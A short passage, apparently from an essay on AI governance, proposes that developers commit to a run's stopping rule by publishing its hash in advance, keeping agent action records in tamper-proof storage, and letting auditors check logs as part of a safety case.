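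A developer could protect most of its secrets by publishing a hash of the stopping rule before the run and the rule itself months later. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for records of what agents do, and the same storage could hold the rule and every change to it. An auditor would also need to see the run's logs, since a hash can't show that the developer followed the rule. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case, so the company could include the stopping rule in that case and have the auditors check it too.
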